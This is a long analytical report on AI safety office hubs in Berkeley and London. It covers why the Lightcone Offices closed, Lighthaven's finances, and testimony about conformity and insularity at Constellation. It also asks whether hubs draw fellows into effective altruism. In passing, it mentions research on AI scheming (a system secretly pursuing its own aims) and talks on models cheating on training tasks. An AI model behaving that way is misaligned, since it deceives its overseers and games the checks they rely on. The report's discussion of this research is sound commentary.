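Habryka also admitted that he had given in to strong social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, which he called "probably a terrible mistake". For a research office it probably was, since social ease is a bad guide to the quality of a person's ideas.

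He reported that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in their current social surroundings, and that some believed they had done better work after leaving Berkeley. He didn't know whether their output had actually improved. His community had become more professional and he liked it less, so he also suspected that he was inventing elaborate reasons for preferring the past, as people in that position often do.

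### Why Pace wanted to stop

Pace's reasons were more practical. Lightcone was already working on a second site, and he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week, and ideally half, in an office to know how well it was running. An office also left him little room to experiment, because once the team had promised people desks, its main job was to provide them and stay out of the way.

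He thought the team had invested too much in SERI MATS participants before it knew them. He would have preferred to meet them at a four-day workshop and then choose a few to support for longer.

Pace was also disappointed by how little members did for one another. He mentioned exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how AI systems acquire their values. But most new projects were between people who already had a long history together. Nobody wrote songs or made up stories about the place, which he took as a sign that people weren't fully committed to it.

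The lack of new collaborations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Offices were open for only about 19 months. New neighbours on the Paris campus took longer than that to publish more together, and a SERI MATS participant had only ten or eleven weeks. Still, the team had opened the Offices largely to help people find collaborators, and it could see that few had.

Pace was uneasy about the newcomers too. He thought many recent arrivals in effective altruism wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people more than to work out what was right. One member told him he often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about a piece of research or trying to learn how the field handed out rewards, because the questions sounded the same. Another person had joined to help find "The next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", two of the best-known thinkers in AI alignment, but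 knew little about Yudkowsky and had picked up the phrase from a colleague.

These stories are a little unfair to newcomers. A fellow whose stipend ends in March has to learn how grants work, and can still be sincerely interested in the research. If standing with funders helped decide who got a desk, newcomers also had good reason to pay attention to it.

Before the announcement, Pace spoke to the leaders of the three resident organisations and to 13 other users, for about 45 minutes each. They described several good effects of the Offices that he hadn't known about, and he became more hopeful about building something similar in future. The team seems to have already decided to close by then, since he was asking people how the closure would affect them. The Offices closed on 24 March 2023.

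### What readers objected to

When Lightcone published its reasons that month, several readers couldn't see what most of them had to do with an office. One asked repeatedly how the Offices had contributed to the problems Habryka listed. Habryka had argued, for example, that companies should not train models directly on the internet, but closing an office in Berkeley would not stop them. The reader added that a movement could do harm overall while some of the projects supporting it did good, and that the mood at the Offices seemed to have discouraged people from speeding up AI.

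The team replied that a large part of the Offices' effect was to cause people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Pace compared the Offices to a department in a company whose chief executive is stealing money. The department's staff may do their jobs well, but they are still helping the company.

Pace also described how an office could do harm directly. A charismatic person with terrible ethics could get a desk because of a good reputation in the movement, recruit talented people who expect to do good, and lead them into something corrupt. He thought Bankman-Fried could have gotten a desk just by asking if the Offices had existed five years earlier.

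That is plausible, given how much the admission rule relied on reputation, but it didn't happen at the Offices. Lightcone also gave no figure for how many members went to AI companies, and some of them would have gone anyway. The readers were right that most of the list, even if true, is evidence against the movement, not the office. The criticisms that do apply to the office are about how it admitted people, whom it kept out and how little its members worked together.

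Those criticisms rely on two people's accounts, but both were criticising their own work and had little to gain from doing so. Pace expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying. But the team already owned the building for its next project, so it gave up less by closing the Offices than a hub with nothing else to run would.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a philosopher who had been at Oxford in the movement's early days disputed Lightcone's verdict on effective altruism, pointing to the lives saved by donations to malaria charities. He added that if raising concerns about AI had sped up its development, as Habryka feared, the rationalist institutions that Pace admired shared the blame.

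Another reader thought the money could have done more elsewhere. He assumed that the Offices held 30 full-time workers who would each have been a third less productive without them, so the Offices added the work of ten people. He said he could house, pay and give desks to 50 new people in Europe for what he believed was the same price, $185,000 a month.

But the $185,000 figure was wrong because it counted the yearly cost of staff time as a monthly cost. The correct sum is about $116,000, which would support 31 people at his prices. With 100 regular members instead of 30, the Offices would have added the work of 33 people. That makes the two options roughly equal, although not all the members were full-time and the one-third was a guess. Pace doubted that 50 people would do useful work just because someone paid them, and thought free resources helped only where good teams already existed.

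### Lighthaven

The team's next project was Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and residential programmes. Lightcone had bought the site, a run-down Berkeley hotel called the Rose Garden Inn, for $16.5 million with a loan from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk. Renovation cost about $6 million more. The campus has seven buildings with roughly 30,000 square feet and more than 30 bedrooms. Lightcone had planned to move the Offices there.

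Habryka designed the campus around conversations of two to six people. It has many nooks, indoors and out, most of them comfortable for no more than about eight. In a conference-centre hallway, by contrast, people have to stand, and a good conversation can draw 20 listeners.

| | Lightcone Offices | Lighthaven |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Desks | Conferences, residential programmes and lodging |
| Long-term users | Over 100 | 10 to 20, including Lightcone's staff |
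| Price | Free to members | Usually paid, with discounts for favoured projects |
| Premises | Rented | Owned, with a $20 million mortgage |
| Yearly cost | About $1.4 million, more with the second floor | $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million in interest |

In early 2025 a reader asked why Lightcone was putting so much into Lighthaven when it had thought the Offices might be harmful. Lightcone answered that it now charged for most things, which made the social dynamics "a lot less weird and sycophantic". People with free desks depend on the organisers' good opinion and may hesitate to disagree with them, while paying customers can criticise the organisers and book another venue next time.

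The team also said it felt good about supporting everyone in its small group of permanent residents, which it had not felt about the 100 or more people at the Offices. It considered Lighthaven more selective than the Offices, and also less insular because its big events bring in people from neighbouring communities.

Charging still leaves the hosts with discretion, though. For groups it already knew, Lightcone set the price halfway between its own extra cost and the most the group said it would pay. If hosting a programme cost Lightcone $30,000 and the programme would pay up to $60,000, the price was $45,000. Lightcone has also offered large discounts, and sometimes free use, to projects it thinks make the world better. A project organiser with little money therefore still has a reason to stay on good terms with the team.

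Fellows may feel a similar pressure. Lightcone Infrastructure wrote in 2024 that it would "pick the best" people from the events and fellowships at Lighthaven and build a more permanent community from them. At the time, it had six supported residents apart from its own staff. Most visitors will never think of competing for so few places, but anyone who does will want the team's approval at least as much as members of the Offices did.

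Renting to outsiders can also bring in people the team distrusts. Mikhail Samin, who advised against donating to Lightcone, objected to Lighthaven hosting an event where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke. One of Habryka's regrets about the Offices was that they had helped AI companies.

Lightcone had little choice about charging in any case. It returned about half of the money it had received from FTX's grant fund and spent another 15% of it on legal fees. Good Ventures stopped accepting Coefficient Giving's recommendations to fund Lightcone. By 2024 Lightcone had lost two of its three biggest funders and could hardly have afforded to give 100 people free desks.

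Other hubs would find it hard to copy the model, since one that exists mainly to give newcomers desks would have to become partly a conference business. *Lighthaven DC*, a 2026 study of whether Washington could support a similar venue, found that nonprofit coworking spaces in the field tend to rely on grants or donors. Their users leave when a project fails or outgrows the space. The study estimated that a Washington venue would struggle to support itself on desks, conferences or evening events alone, but could do so by combining any two of them.

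### Lighthaven in 2025 and 2026

Lighthaven took in $1.8 million in 2024, $800,000 less than its costs. The next year was its busiest so far. Over 600 people came to LessOnline, Lightcone's festival for bloggers, and in November 41 writers stayed for Inkhaven, a residency that required them to publish a post every day. Residents paid between $2,000 and $4,000, and about half needed financial help.

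Lightcone Infrastructure reported in December 2025 that Lighthaven had earned about $3.2 million that year and spent $3.6 million. About $300,000 of the costs were property tax, which Lightcone will get back if it wins an exemption. Without the tax, the venue would nearly have broken even.

But Lighthaven was about to lose its largest customer, MATS, which was moving to its own premises. MATS had booked Lighthaven for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the year's revenue. Lightcone didn't expect to replace all the bookings within a year, but it expected to earn more in the long run because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client. MATS also left LISA for its own office, so a hub probably can't count on keeping a programme that has grown enough to fill a building.

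Lightcone also warned in December 2025 that it would probably shut down and begin selling Lighthaven if it couldn't raise $1.4 million for the coming year. It wanted $2 million to carry on as before. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed donations of $1,457,155, just above the minimum.

Lighthaven looked financially healthier than its parent. In the first half of 2026, it was projecting revenue of $3.5 million for the year, enough to pay all its interest, according to *Lighthaven DC*. But it still had few bookings for the autumn.

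## How a shared office affects what people say and believe

When Lightcone closed its Berkeley Offices, Habryka reported that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in their social surroundings. A hub makes those surroundings harder to escape. A fellow may eat lunch with her next employer, the grantmaker who will read her application and a friend whose research she privately thinks is a mistake. Over several months, that could change what she says about AI and perhaps what she believes.

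### How people in a hub could come to agree

The managers might admit people who already agree with one another. A newcomer might adopt the opinions of senior researchers or funders because they know more than she does or because she hopes for their help. She might also notice which opinions interest people at lunch and keep the others to herself. People who disagree might get tired of arguing and leave.

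Agreement that people had before joining a hub is a selection effect, while a change that the hub causes in them is an influence effect. Departures are hard to classify because they change the group without changing anyone's mind.

Suppose 12 of 20 fellows at a hub think loss of control is the greatest danger from AI, and eight doubt it. A year later, 75% of the fellows still there think so. Four of the doubters may have left, leaving 12 believers out of 16, or three may have changed their minds, making 15 out of 20. A survey of current fellows would give the same result in both cases. To tell which happened, the hub would have to survey all 20 on the first day and again a year later, including anyone who had left.

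| Route to agreement | What the surveys would find |
|---|---|
| Admitting people who agree | Fellows' views are alike on the first day and differ from those of rejected applicants with similar skills |
| Deferring to senior people or funders | Fellows' anonymous answers move towards the views of the senior people they spend time with |
| Learning which views are respected | Answers that fellows give under their own names change more than their anonymous answers |
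| Dissenters leaving | Leavers disagreed more than stayers from the start, and few individuals change their minds |

Fellows might also change their minds because of news about AI, which they would see wherever they worked. Comparing them with fellows on the same programme who work from home would help to separate the effect of the news from that of the office.

It is reasonable for a fellow with three months' experience to defer somewhat to a colleague with ten years' experience. This becomes a problem when other people count the fellow's opinion as independent. A grantmaker who hears five people at lunch praise a research plan may not realise that four of them got their opinion from the fifth.

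None of the hubs appears to have published surveys like these, so most of the evidence is testimony.

### Omega's account of Constellation in 2023

The most detailed complaint about a hub's culture dates from spring 2023, when Redwood still ran Constellation. Omega, the shared account of the anonymous critics who also objected to Redwood's ties with its main funder, wrote that more than ten people, five of them Constellation members, had described pressure to conform or defer to others there, for example in lunchtime conversations. These people also felt less free in the office than they would have liked. Another group of five to ten people, including two or three members, felt that others saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues, both inside Constellation and outside it.

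The critics had talked privately with current and former Redwood staff and with people who had spent time around the office. They didn't say how many people they asked, so their figures are minimums and can't be turned into rates. Ten unhappy people would be a more serious problem in an office of 40 than in one of 200. The two groups may also overlap.

Because the ten critics were anonymous, readers also can't tell whether they came from ten different teams or one circle of friends, or whether some were describing the same incident. Nor can outsiders check whether the critics had a grievance against Redwood or competed with it for grants. But as with the complaint about funding ties, people who hoped for grants had good reason not to sign.

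Omega's lead writer thought anonymity had improved the work by making it easier to seek the truth without worrying about status. The writer also admitted they had not checked some contributions carefully enough before publication, and planned to show later drafts to five to ten reviewers.

The section on Constellation needed several corrections within days. An early version could have been read as a complaint about the Lightcone Offices too. After checking with the section's main contributor, the critics separated events at Constellation from things its members had done elsewhere, and removed a point about unwelcome flirting because the incident hadn't happened at Constellation.

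A reader called Larks then objected that the complaint about social pressure was too broad to mean anything, since every organisation pressures people to behave in certain ways, such as wiping down the exercise machines after use. Omega conceded that the point was hard to judge and added the detail about lunch, explaining that people felt they had to act "in line with what you perceive the funders and senior leadership want".

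The revised complaint is more useful because it identifies whom people were deferring to. It still gives no example of an opinion that someone held back or changed, so it could describe a fellow who kept quiet about her doubts or one who only felt obliged to look serious and work late.

Omega thought the pressure was stronger at Constellation than at the Lightcone Offices or in Open Philanthropy's own offices. If the presence of funders caused the pressure, we would expect it to be stronger at Open Philanthropy, which has more of them in its offices. The difference may be because Constellation put grantmakers beside people who wanted grants, whereas most people in Open Philanthropy's offices already received a salary from it.

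Redwood's leaders said little about any of this. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, wrote that he shared many of the critics' concerns, but his reply was about research output and the mistake of growing too fast. Redwood had privately disputed a related claim that its leaders didn't prioritize work culture or diversity. A manager of Constellation wrote that the office's mission depended on its being a good place to work and talk, and that the team cared about making it welcoming, and he invited people to email him. When another researcher suggested an anonymous form, he replied that Constellation had one for internal use but hadn't set it up for outsiders. The internal form was probably the better channel, because few people would email a manager to say they felt they had to defer to managers.

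One woman who had worked at Constellation, by contrast, said she felt very comfortable there and had never felt that she had to defer or that people valued her more as a possible date than for her ideas. She also said that she was close to people at Redwood, was happy to hold her ground, and sometimes didn't notice things that bothered others. Her experience is compatible with the complaints, because an office that is easy for confident people can still be difficult for everyone else. New fellows without permanent jobs are more likely to find it difficult.

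The critics promised a separate post about Constellation, and the manager planned to reply in more detail once it was published. Omega later said it would write next about two AI companies, Conjecture and Anthropic. Since then Constellation has separated from Redwood, changed its chief executive and grown a lot, so the complaints are about the office as it was before the 2026 fellows arrived.

### Other accounts, from 2023 to 2026

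A visitor to Berkeley heard similar things from other people in February 2023. *The Seeker's Game* presents their experiences as short anonymous stories under Shakespearean names. The visitor interviewed fewer than ten people formally and spoke casually with about 30, mostly people with some involvement in AI alignment, and drew the stories from around ten of them. Nobody knows how typical the stories are, and they concern Berkeley as a whole, not one office.

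"Hamlet", a young safety researcher, had come to Berkeley to find mentors, and he avoided asking basic questions because he feared that people would think him stupid and ignore him. "Brabantio" kept quiet about AI policy because any opinion seemed to commit him to a whole set of others. Neither had changed his mind about AI, but both had learned what was safe to say. "Romeo", who had come for a safety programme, was relieved to be among people who took the end of the world seriously, so a hub may also be the first place where some newcomers can speak freely.

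Some months later, before publication, the interviewer asked everyone whether they still stood by their stories. Speakers had withdrawn or weakened five stories about holding back for professional reasons, one of them only in part. Of the five stories about holding back in social life, one had weakened and two had become stronger. With so few people, the difference may be chance, but career worries might fade as newcomers settle in, while the fear of offending friends remains.

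Friends and colleagues in Berkeley are often the same people. One reader who had made several work trips there of up to six weeks found that more than a quarter of the guests at almost every social event came from their own office, which hadn't happened in Boston, Oxford or Washington. A fellow who annoys someone at lunch may therefore see that person at a party the same evening.

Another researcher compared Constellation with the Future of Humanity Institute, the former Oxford research centre. He thought that if someone arrived with a theory of how aliens might build AI, people at Constellation would discuss it for 15 minutes and go back to work, while four people at the institute might have spent three hours on it at a whiteboard. He also thought that questioning whether AI risk was real would have been more acceptable at the institute. However, he hadn't visited Constellation for a while,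 and he saw value in its focus.

Someone who worked at Constellation replied that jobs explained most of the difference. The institute paid people to study whatever they liked, while most people at Constellation were employed to do particular work. That is a good explanation for the short conversation about aliens, but a weaker one for doubts about AI risk, which bear directly on whether everyone's work is worth doing.

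More recent testimony about Constellation is favourable, though Constellation selected it. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, told Constellation that speaking to people there was "an essential part of how I formed my views" on the threats from AI and on research priorities. That influence isn't evidence of conformity, since people also change their minds when they hear better arguments. Harry Mayne, an Astra fellow in 2026, told Constellation that his mentors and cohort were "constantly challenging your way of thinking". He was praising the research training, so they may have challenged his experiments more than his assumptions about AI.

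The most negative recent account is a reader's 2026 comment at Transformer, a publication about AI, and it doesn't name a hub. The reader wrote that people who join AI safety organisations without sharing the "doom thinking" are made to feel "crazy or ostracized". A second reader agreed, describing outsiders who take courses, volunteer and finally get hired, only to find the culture closed to them. Such treatment might drive dissenters away, but neither reader said who had left or from where. In 2023 Omega's critics knew of at least four people who had left Redwood, considered leaving or turned down work there because of its work culture and lack of diversity, not disagreements about AI.

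### The wider charge of insularity

In late 2025 Celia Ford applied such complaints to the whole field in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Universities couldn't afford to train the largest AI models, and their journals were too slow for researchers who expected human-level AI within a few years, so safety researchers built their own system to train people, fund them and publish their work. Ford thinks they escaped many of academia's faults but lost some of its protection against error, especially review by strangers.

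Ford argues that when funders and researchers live and work in "the same handful of buildings", they may mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can come to dominate the field. The essay discloses that Transformer, its publisher, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which is part of the system Ford criticises.

Ford's main example is mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed the leaders of Anthropic and some grantmakers. Researchers who study language software complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored academic conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. But even a fashionable idea can lose support inside the field. Google DeepMind was cutting back some of its interpretability work in the week the essay appeared.

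A second example concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. A group of researchers warned that studies of scheming could repeat the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language, when scientists saw what they hoped to see. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community had written most of the papers on scheming. They took the danger seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

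Both examples support the claim that the field checks its own work too little, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of sharing an office. The essay doesn't discuss Constellation or LISA, and shared funders, online forums and friendships could produce the same agreement among people who never share an office. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, had heard researchers explain why they didn't publish in academic venues: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." This remark is the closest link to the hubs, because a good hub makes that feeling more common.

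One reader answered the criticism with a list of examples in the comments at Transformer. The AI Security Institute had held a conference to attract academics and run a £15 million grant round, which covered only half the projects it wanted to fund. Most MATS participants published at major conferences, and MATS sponsored one of those conferences. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* had worked closely with the proponents of "AI as normal technology", who expect much slower change. The reader also mentioned a popular book and a journalism fellowship, and doubted that the criticism applied to policy research.

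The points about academics and rival forecasters are the strongest, because those people can tell safety researchers that they are wrong. The book and the fellowship mainly help the field spread its views, as another reader pointed out. The claim about MATS was made without figures, but if it is true, many fellows show their work to strangers.

Other readers disagreed about whether the criticism was still fair. One said it was a few years out of date because programmes now advertise well beyond their old circles, and doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison. Someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed with Ford that people in the field hurry and don't check their assumptions enough.

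People inside the field have made the same criticism. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that 17 experts in 2024 named excessive theorising and insularity as the community's biggest mistakes. These appear to be the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which found more opposition to standard views than the interviewer expected and a field divided on many important questions. Many of the 17 held the traditional view that the main threat is an AI takeover, but others disagreed with it in their interviews, so not all of them were afraid to speak.

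*aog's Shortform*, an online post by aog, defends close intellectual groups but concedes that opinions about advanced AI look "suspiciously correlated", as if people had picked them up from friends and popular writing. Still, aog argues that most people can't build a worldview alone, and that a group with shared assumptions can develop a strange idea without having to justify its starting point to every visitor. The post's proposed remedy is more groups with different assumptions. One reader objected that the claim about correlated opinions was hard to disprove. That objection is fair, because experts who have read the same evidence should agree to some extent.

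### Whether hubs mix people who disagree

The hubs try to counter groupthink with variety. LISA's founders promised to guard against groupthink, and Fox and colleagues described an office that would be a "melting pot" of researchers who think differently. They planned to back many lines of research so that the projects wouldn't all fail for the same reason. LISA also planned research fellowships whose holders would meet its research director every two weeks for criticism of their work.

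Backing many projects is a sensible precaution against choosing the wrong method, but it gives less protection against a mistake that everyone shares, since LISA also chose residents who agreed with its mission. Fox and colleagues listed early speakers including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who came from different institutions but all work on AI safety. A research director who helped admit a fellow might also be slow to tell her that the whole project was misconceived.

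People at Constellation differ mainly in who employs them. Visiting Fellows include people from think tanks, governments and AI companies, but they already work in or close to the field. The hub also held a policy workshop in August 2024 and a day of technical talks for people from industry in November 2025.

These events affect the range of opinion differently. A briefing for senior officials mostly conveys the field's views to outsiders, unless the officials argue back. The weekly seminar can expose people in the office to criticism if the organisers invite critics. At least one staff member has experience of this. Before joining, Rachel Weinberg founded The Curve, which Constellation describes as a conference for people with different views on contentious questions about AI.

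The regulars also disagree more than Constellation's admission test might suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* forecast very rapid progress. Jaime Sevilla runs Epoch AI, where, according to aog, a group of researchers came to expect slower progress, feel optimistic about alignment and worry about overregulation. A fellow who eats with both men in the same week will hear two very different forecasts, each from someone who can defend it.

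The hubs seem to widen a newcomer's views on how soon powerful AI will arrive and what to do about it, but she probably won't hear from anyone who thinks the whole subject is a distraction. Both forecasters believe that AI could transform the world and that its risks deserve careful study. A weekly lunch with a well-informed sceptic would be an easy way for her to hear the case against worrying at all.

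### What fellows say about AI companies

A fellow who thinks Anthropic is making the world more dangerous may share a table with its employees and people whose stipends it pays. "Taurus", in *The Seeker's Game*, was in a similar position. He doubted it was good for the world that Google provided cloud computing to Anthropic, but he didn't tell his friends who worked there, because they might wonder whether he was on their side. He also thought he might apply for a job at the company. By the time of publication, he was less cautious with friends but still held back with people he knew less well.

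"Othello" thought his friend's work at an AI company could turn out to be anything from insignificant to the end of civilisation. He didn't tell his friend because he wasn't sure and saying it might have ended the friendship. His position had hardened by the time the story appeared.

Both conversations predate Anthropic's fellowship, and neither man said he worked at a hub. The same motives would apply to a company's fellows at Constellation, probably more strongly, since the sponsor pays them and may later hire them. But no published account describes a sponsor telling a fellow what to say, or a fellow losing a desk or a job offer for criticising a sponsor. Ford's sources generally thought people handled the tension between companies and safety researchers in good faith.

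The evidence of restraint is better for the companies' own employees. According to Transformer, from about 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish and post. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers for unflattering implications. Researchers avoided some projects because they didn't expect permission to publish. The account is about publications rather than conversations, but a company employee may also not be free to tell a fellow everything about the dangers of the company's models.

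People at the hub can also influence the company. Marks works at Anthropic and credits people at Constellation with shaping his views. One reader of aog's post pointed out that Anthropic as a whole takes the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals much less seriously than the researchers around Constellation do. If those researchers stopped talking to company staff to protect their independence, they would lose the chance to persuade them.

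Some people in the field criticise AI companies openly. Transformer reported that Daniel Filan, now a researcher at METR, compared the situation to the three biggest oil companies all having founders who were very worried about climate change. He suggested that anyone who heard that might think something was going wrong. A researcher with a reputation and a salary can say this more easily than a fellow in the last month of a stipend.

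Constellation could find out how much fellows hold back criticism of AI companies, because Astra, Anthropic and OpenAI fellows can all work in its building. At the end of each programme, it could ask fellows anonymously whether they had kept such a criticism to themselves, which company it was about and why. If Anthropic's fellows mostly kept quiet about Anthropic and OpenAI's about OpenAI, the sponsor would be the likely reason, but if all three groups held back equally about both companies, the cause would more likely be the people they eat lunch with.

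## Whether the hubs draw newer fellows into effective altruism

Months of shared lunches could change a fellow's opinion of AI companies. They could also draw her into effective altruism, even if she had barely heard of it when she applied. Whether that happens depends partly on what counts as belonging to the movement.

### Four kinds of tie

A fellow can be tied to EA through money, her hub's staff and directors, her friends and colleagues, or her own beliefs and identity. Fellows often have some of these ties but not others.

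Suppose a former civil servant from Ottawa joins Astra's strategy and governance stream. Coefficient Giving, where her mentor works, has paid much of the building's costs, and the hub's interim chief executive used to work for the Centre for Effective Altruism. By November she has two close friends in effective altruism, one of whom has agreed to be her referee. She came to Berkeley because she thought AI could help someone build a biological weapon, and she still thinks so. But she gives money to the hospice that nursed her father, finds it cold to rank charities by lives saved per dollar, and would be surprised if anyone called her an effective altruist.

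She has ties to EA through money, staff and friends, but not through her beliefs. Conversely, an engineer who joined EA at university and gives away a tenth of his salary could do the OpenAI fellowship from his flat and never enter a hub.

The funding and the staff were there before the civil servant arrived, so neither is evidence that the hub changed her. Her friendships are new, but most people make friends where they work. The claim that hubs draw people into EA is interesting mainly if it means hubs change what fellows believe or how they describe themselves.

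A fellow can accept effective altruism's ideas without calling herself an effective altruist. She might come to agree that she should help strangers abroad as readily as her neighbours, and that some charities do far more good than others, but refuse the name because it sounds arrogant or reminds her of FTX.

### Advertising on effective altruism sites

CEA runs a board on effectivealtruism.org that lists internships, courses, fellowships and other short-term opportunities. Its entry for Constellation's 2026 Astra round gives "Direct/increased engagement with EA" as one of four "routes to impact". Taken alone, that makes it look like Constellation offers its fellows a way into the movement.

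The phrase comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), though. CEA's *EA Opportunities*, an older home page for the board, lists nearly the same words as one of four standard routes to impact, and every entry had to offer at least two of them. Visitors could also filter entries by route, with five to choose from. The label also appears on the current version, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, beside a directory where early-career professionals can leave their details for employers, which is not a Constellation programme.

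It isn't clear who chose the label for Astra. CEA takes most of its entries from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, two careers organisations, and AI wrote the description of the fellowship. Constellation may have ticked the box if it submitted the entry itself. An editor or software seems more likely, because Constellation's entries don't all have the label. The entry for its 2025 Astra round doesn't have it, and neither does the 2026 entry on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* for the Visiting Fellowship.

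| Route to impact | Astra, 2025 | Astra, 2026 | Visiting Fellowship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct impact on an important cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Building skills and career capital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning about important causes | Yes | No | No |
| Testing fit for a career | Yes | No | No |
| Networking around AI governance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Engagement with EA | No | Yes | No |

Astra fellows and Visiting Fellows share a building and lunches, so one group is unlikely to meet effective altruists much more often than the other. The label is evidence of how the board sorts its entries, not of what Constellation promises.

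Advertising on such sites could still affect who applies, although the Opportunities board probably has a small effect. In *No one knows what the Opportunities board is, and other updates*, Stenlund (2025) described asking a group of very online effective altruists about the board, none of whom had heard of it. In the movement's 2024 survey, 3.7% of respondents named the board among the largest positive influences on their ability to have an impact.

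Other channels matter more than the hubs. ARENA advertises in a few narrow places, including the 80,000 Hours job board and AI safety Slack channels, because it wants applicants who already know something about the field. It had about 370 applications for 30 places at its January 2026 bootcamp at LISA. The participants included one person who worked on building the effective altruism movement, seven software engineers and seven current or recent doctoral students. ARENA sorted participants by occupation, so some of the others may also have belonged to the movement. MATS posted the call for its autumn 2026 cohort on the Effective Altruism Forum, but also wrote that it was looking for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook.

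Constellation also recruits in places with no connection to EA. In September 2025 the computer science department at the University of Southern California sent its doctoral students an announcement of the Astra Fellowship, in the CS@USC Newsletter's *[PhD] Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025). The announcement, which Constellation wrote, describes projects and careers in AI safety and doesn't mention EA. A student who answered it could have arrived in Berkeley without knowing that the hub had any link to EA.

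This advertising affects who joins a cohort, and it can influence the other fellows only indirectly, through the people they meet. If ten people in a cohort of 30 are effective altruists, the other 20 will probably get to know some of them.

### Effective altruism events in the buildings

LISA has the clearest examples. In May 2026, it timed its fireside chat with William MacAskill to follow EA Global London, part of the movement's main conference series, and 127 people signed up in advance. In the invitation, LISA mentioned that MacAskill co-founded EA and wrote a bestseller on longtermism, but gave more space to his recent work on AI, including AI-enabled coups and possible deals between people and AI systems. The host was Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer and formerly headed communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. A fellow in the audience would have heard about AI from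 two people with long histories in the movement.

LISA also helped to host *Reflect & Connect*, a morning of guided small-group discussion for people who worked in AI safety and had been to the conference. Lunch at the hub followed for anyone who wanted to keep talking. The event filled up, and 55 people were on the list. LISA evidently expected many of its contacts to have spent the weekend at an EA conference.

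Some of them probably went for work. MIT FutureTech (2026), a university research group, sent a team to the same conference and reported meetings with the World Bank, the British government's AI institute, Epoch and Longview Philanthropy. It wrote about the trip much as it might about any academic conference. A LISA fellow who wants a job at the government institute has the same reason to attend, whatever she thinks of effective altruism.

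The connection is looser for most of what happens at LISA. EA UK, which supports the movement in Britain, keeps a calendar of London events that it considers "EA or EA-adjacent". Of 16 entries in mid-2026, five were at LISA: two hackathons, a film screening, an evening for professionals considering a move into AI safety, and a community social. Seven others, which had the least to do with AI, were socials for people interested in effective giving, all held at a wine bar in Shoreditch.

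In Berkeley, Constellation doesn't appear to have advertised any event as an EA event, but events at other AI safety venues there have been openly linked to EA. Lighthaven hosted *EAGxBerkeley 2026*, an August conference for around 500 people on a range of causes. An organiser with the local group East Bay EA once invited members to lunch at Prospect, then the area's newest AI safety hub, to prepare for an EA Global conference. The organiser particularly welcomed people who had never been to one.

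Mox is the hub most open about its ties to EA and the only one whose founders set out to build an EA community. In *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025), a Manifund funding application, they wrote that they wanted "a thriving SF scene of EAs and related folks", besides the mix of effective altruists, safety researchers and technology companies that Mox later advertised. They had prepared that text for Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, so they had an incentive to emphasize EA.

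Even so, the application is mostly about people in San Francisco who were already effective altruists and had no place to meet, and gathering them in one building doesn't convert anyone. But because Mox is open about the movement, it is a better place than Constellation to look for signs that a hub influences fellows to join.

### Newcomers who may never hear the name

LISA recruits people from outside the field as well as from EA conferences. Its evening event for professionals, *How can I make AI go well?*, gave priority to people who did not yet work in AI safety. It offered short talks on gaps in the field and the skills that non-research jobs require, then matched guests for rounds of speed networking. The invitation doesn't mention EA. EA UK's calendar listed the event, but someone who heard about it from a colleague might have left without learning that EA existed.

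Constellation's largest advertised gatherings are for people in the industry. At *Unsupervised Learning 2.0*, an invitation-only day in November 2025, speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government discussed subjects such as models that learn to cheat on their training tasks. Constellation wrote that it welcomed "thoughtful critics and varied perspectives". xAI also sent a speaker to an earlier edition, *Unsupervised Learning* (2025).

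Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and previously co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, spoke at both events. Few people have done more to shape EA, but he was there to talk about AI. A fellow can talk with someone like him several times without learning how he thinks people should give to charity.

Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. EA almost certainly did not grow nearly as fast, so a larger share of applicants must now come from outside EA. The share among admitted fellows could have changed much less if mentors prefer people with familiar backgrounds.

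Money from AI companies also makes fellows less dependent on EA funders. An Anthropic fellow at Constellation receives her stipend from the company, though she works in a building that Coefficient Giving has subsidised. If she dislikes EA, she can finish the programme and apply to Anthropic for a job without asking an EA funder for anything.

People in London who want an office with a broader EA purpose have had an alternative to LISA. Arcadia Impact, the parent of LASR Labs, began as London EA Hub and ran its own coworking space. When asked early in 2024 how it differed from LISA, Arcadia replied that the two had no official connection and that only a few people used both offices. Arcadia held events for students and young professionals who were new to the arguments about AI, while LISA concentrated on people already doing relevant research. LASR's presence at LISA has since brought Arcadia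 and LISA closer, but the EA groups that Arcadia supported at four universities are a more obvious way into the movement than a desk at LISA.

A hub description that doesn't mention effective altruism (EA) is weak evidence that the hub has no ties to the movement. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, written in 2022 by ES and Vaidehi, two members of East Bay EA, named Lightcone and Constellation as the two main offices for the area's longtermist effective altruists. The Centre for Effective Altruism and FTX's grant fund both had staff at Constellation. The guide also warned visitors that they might feel alienated in Berkeley if they didn't share longtermist beliefs.

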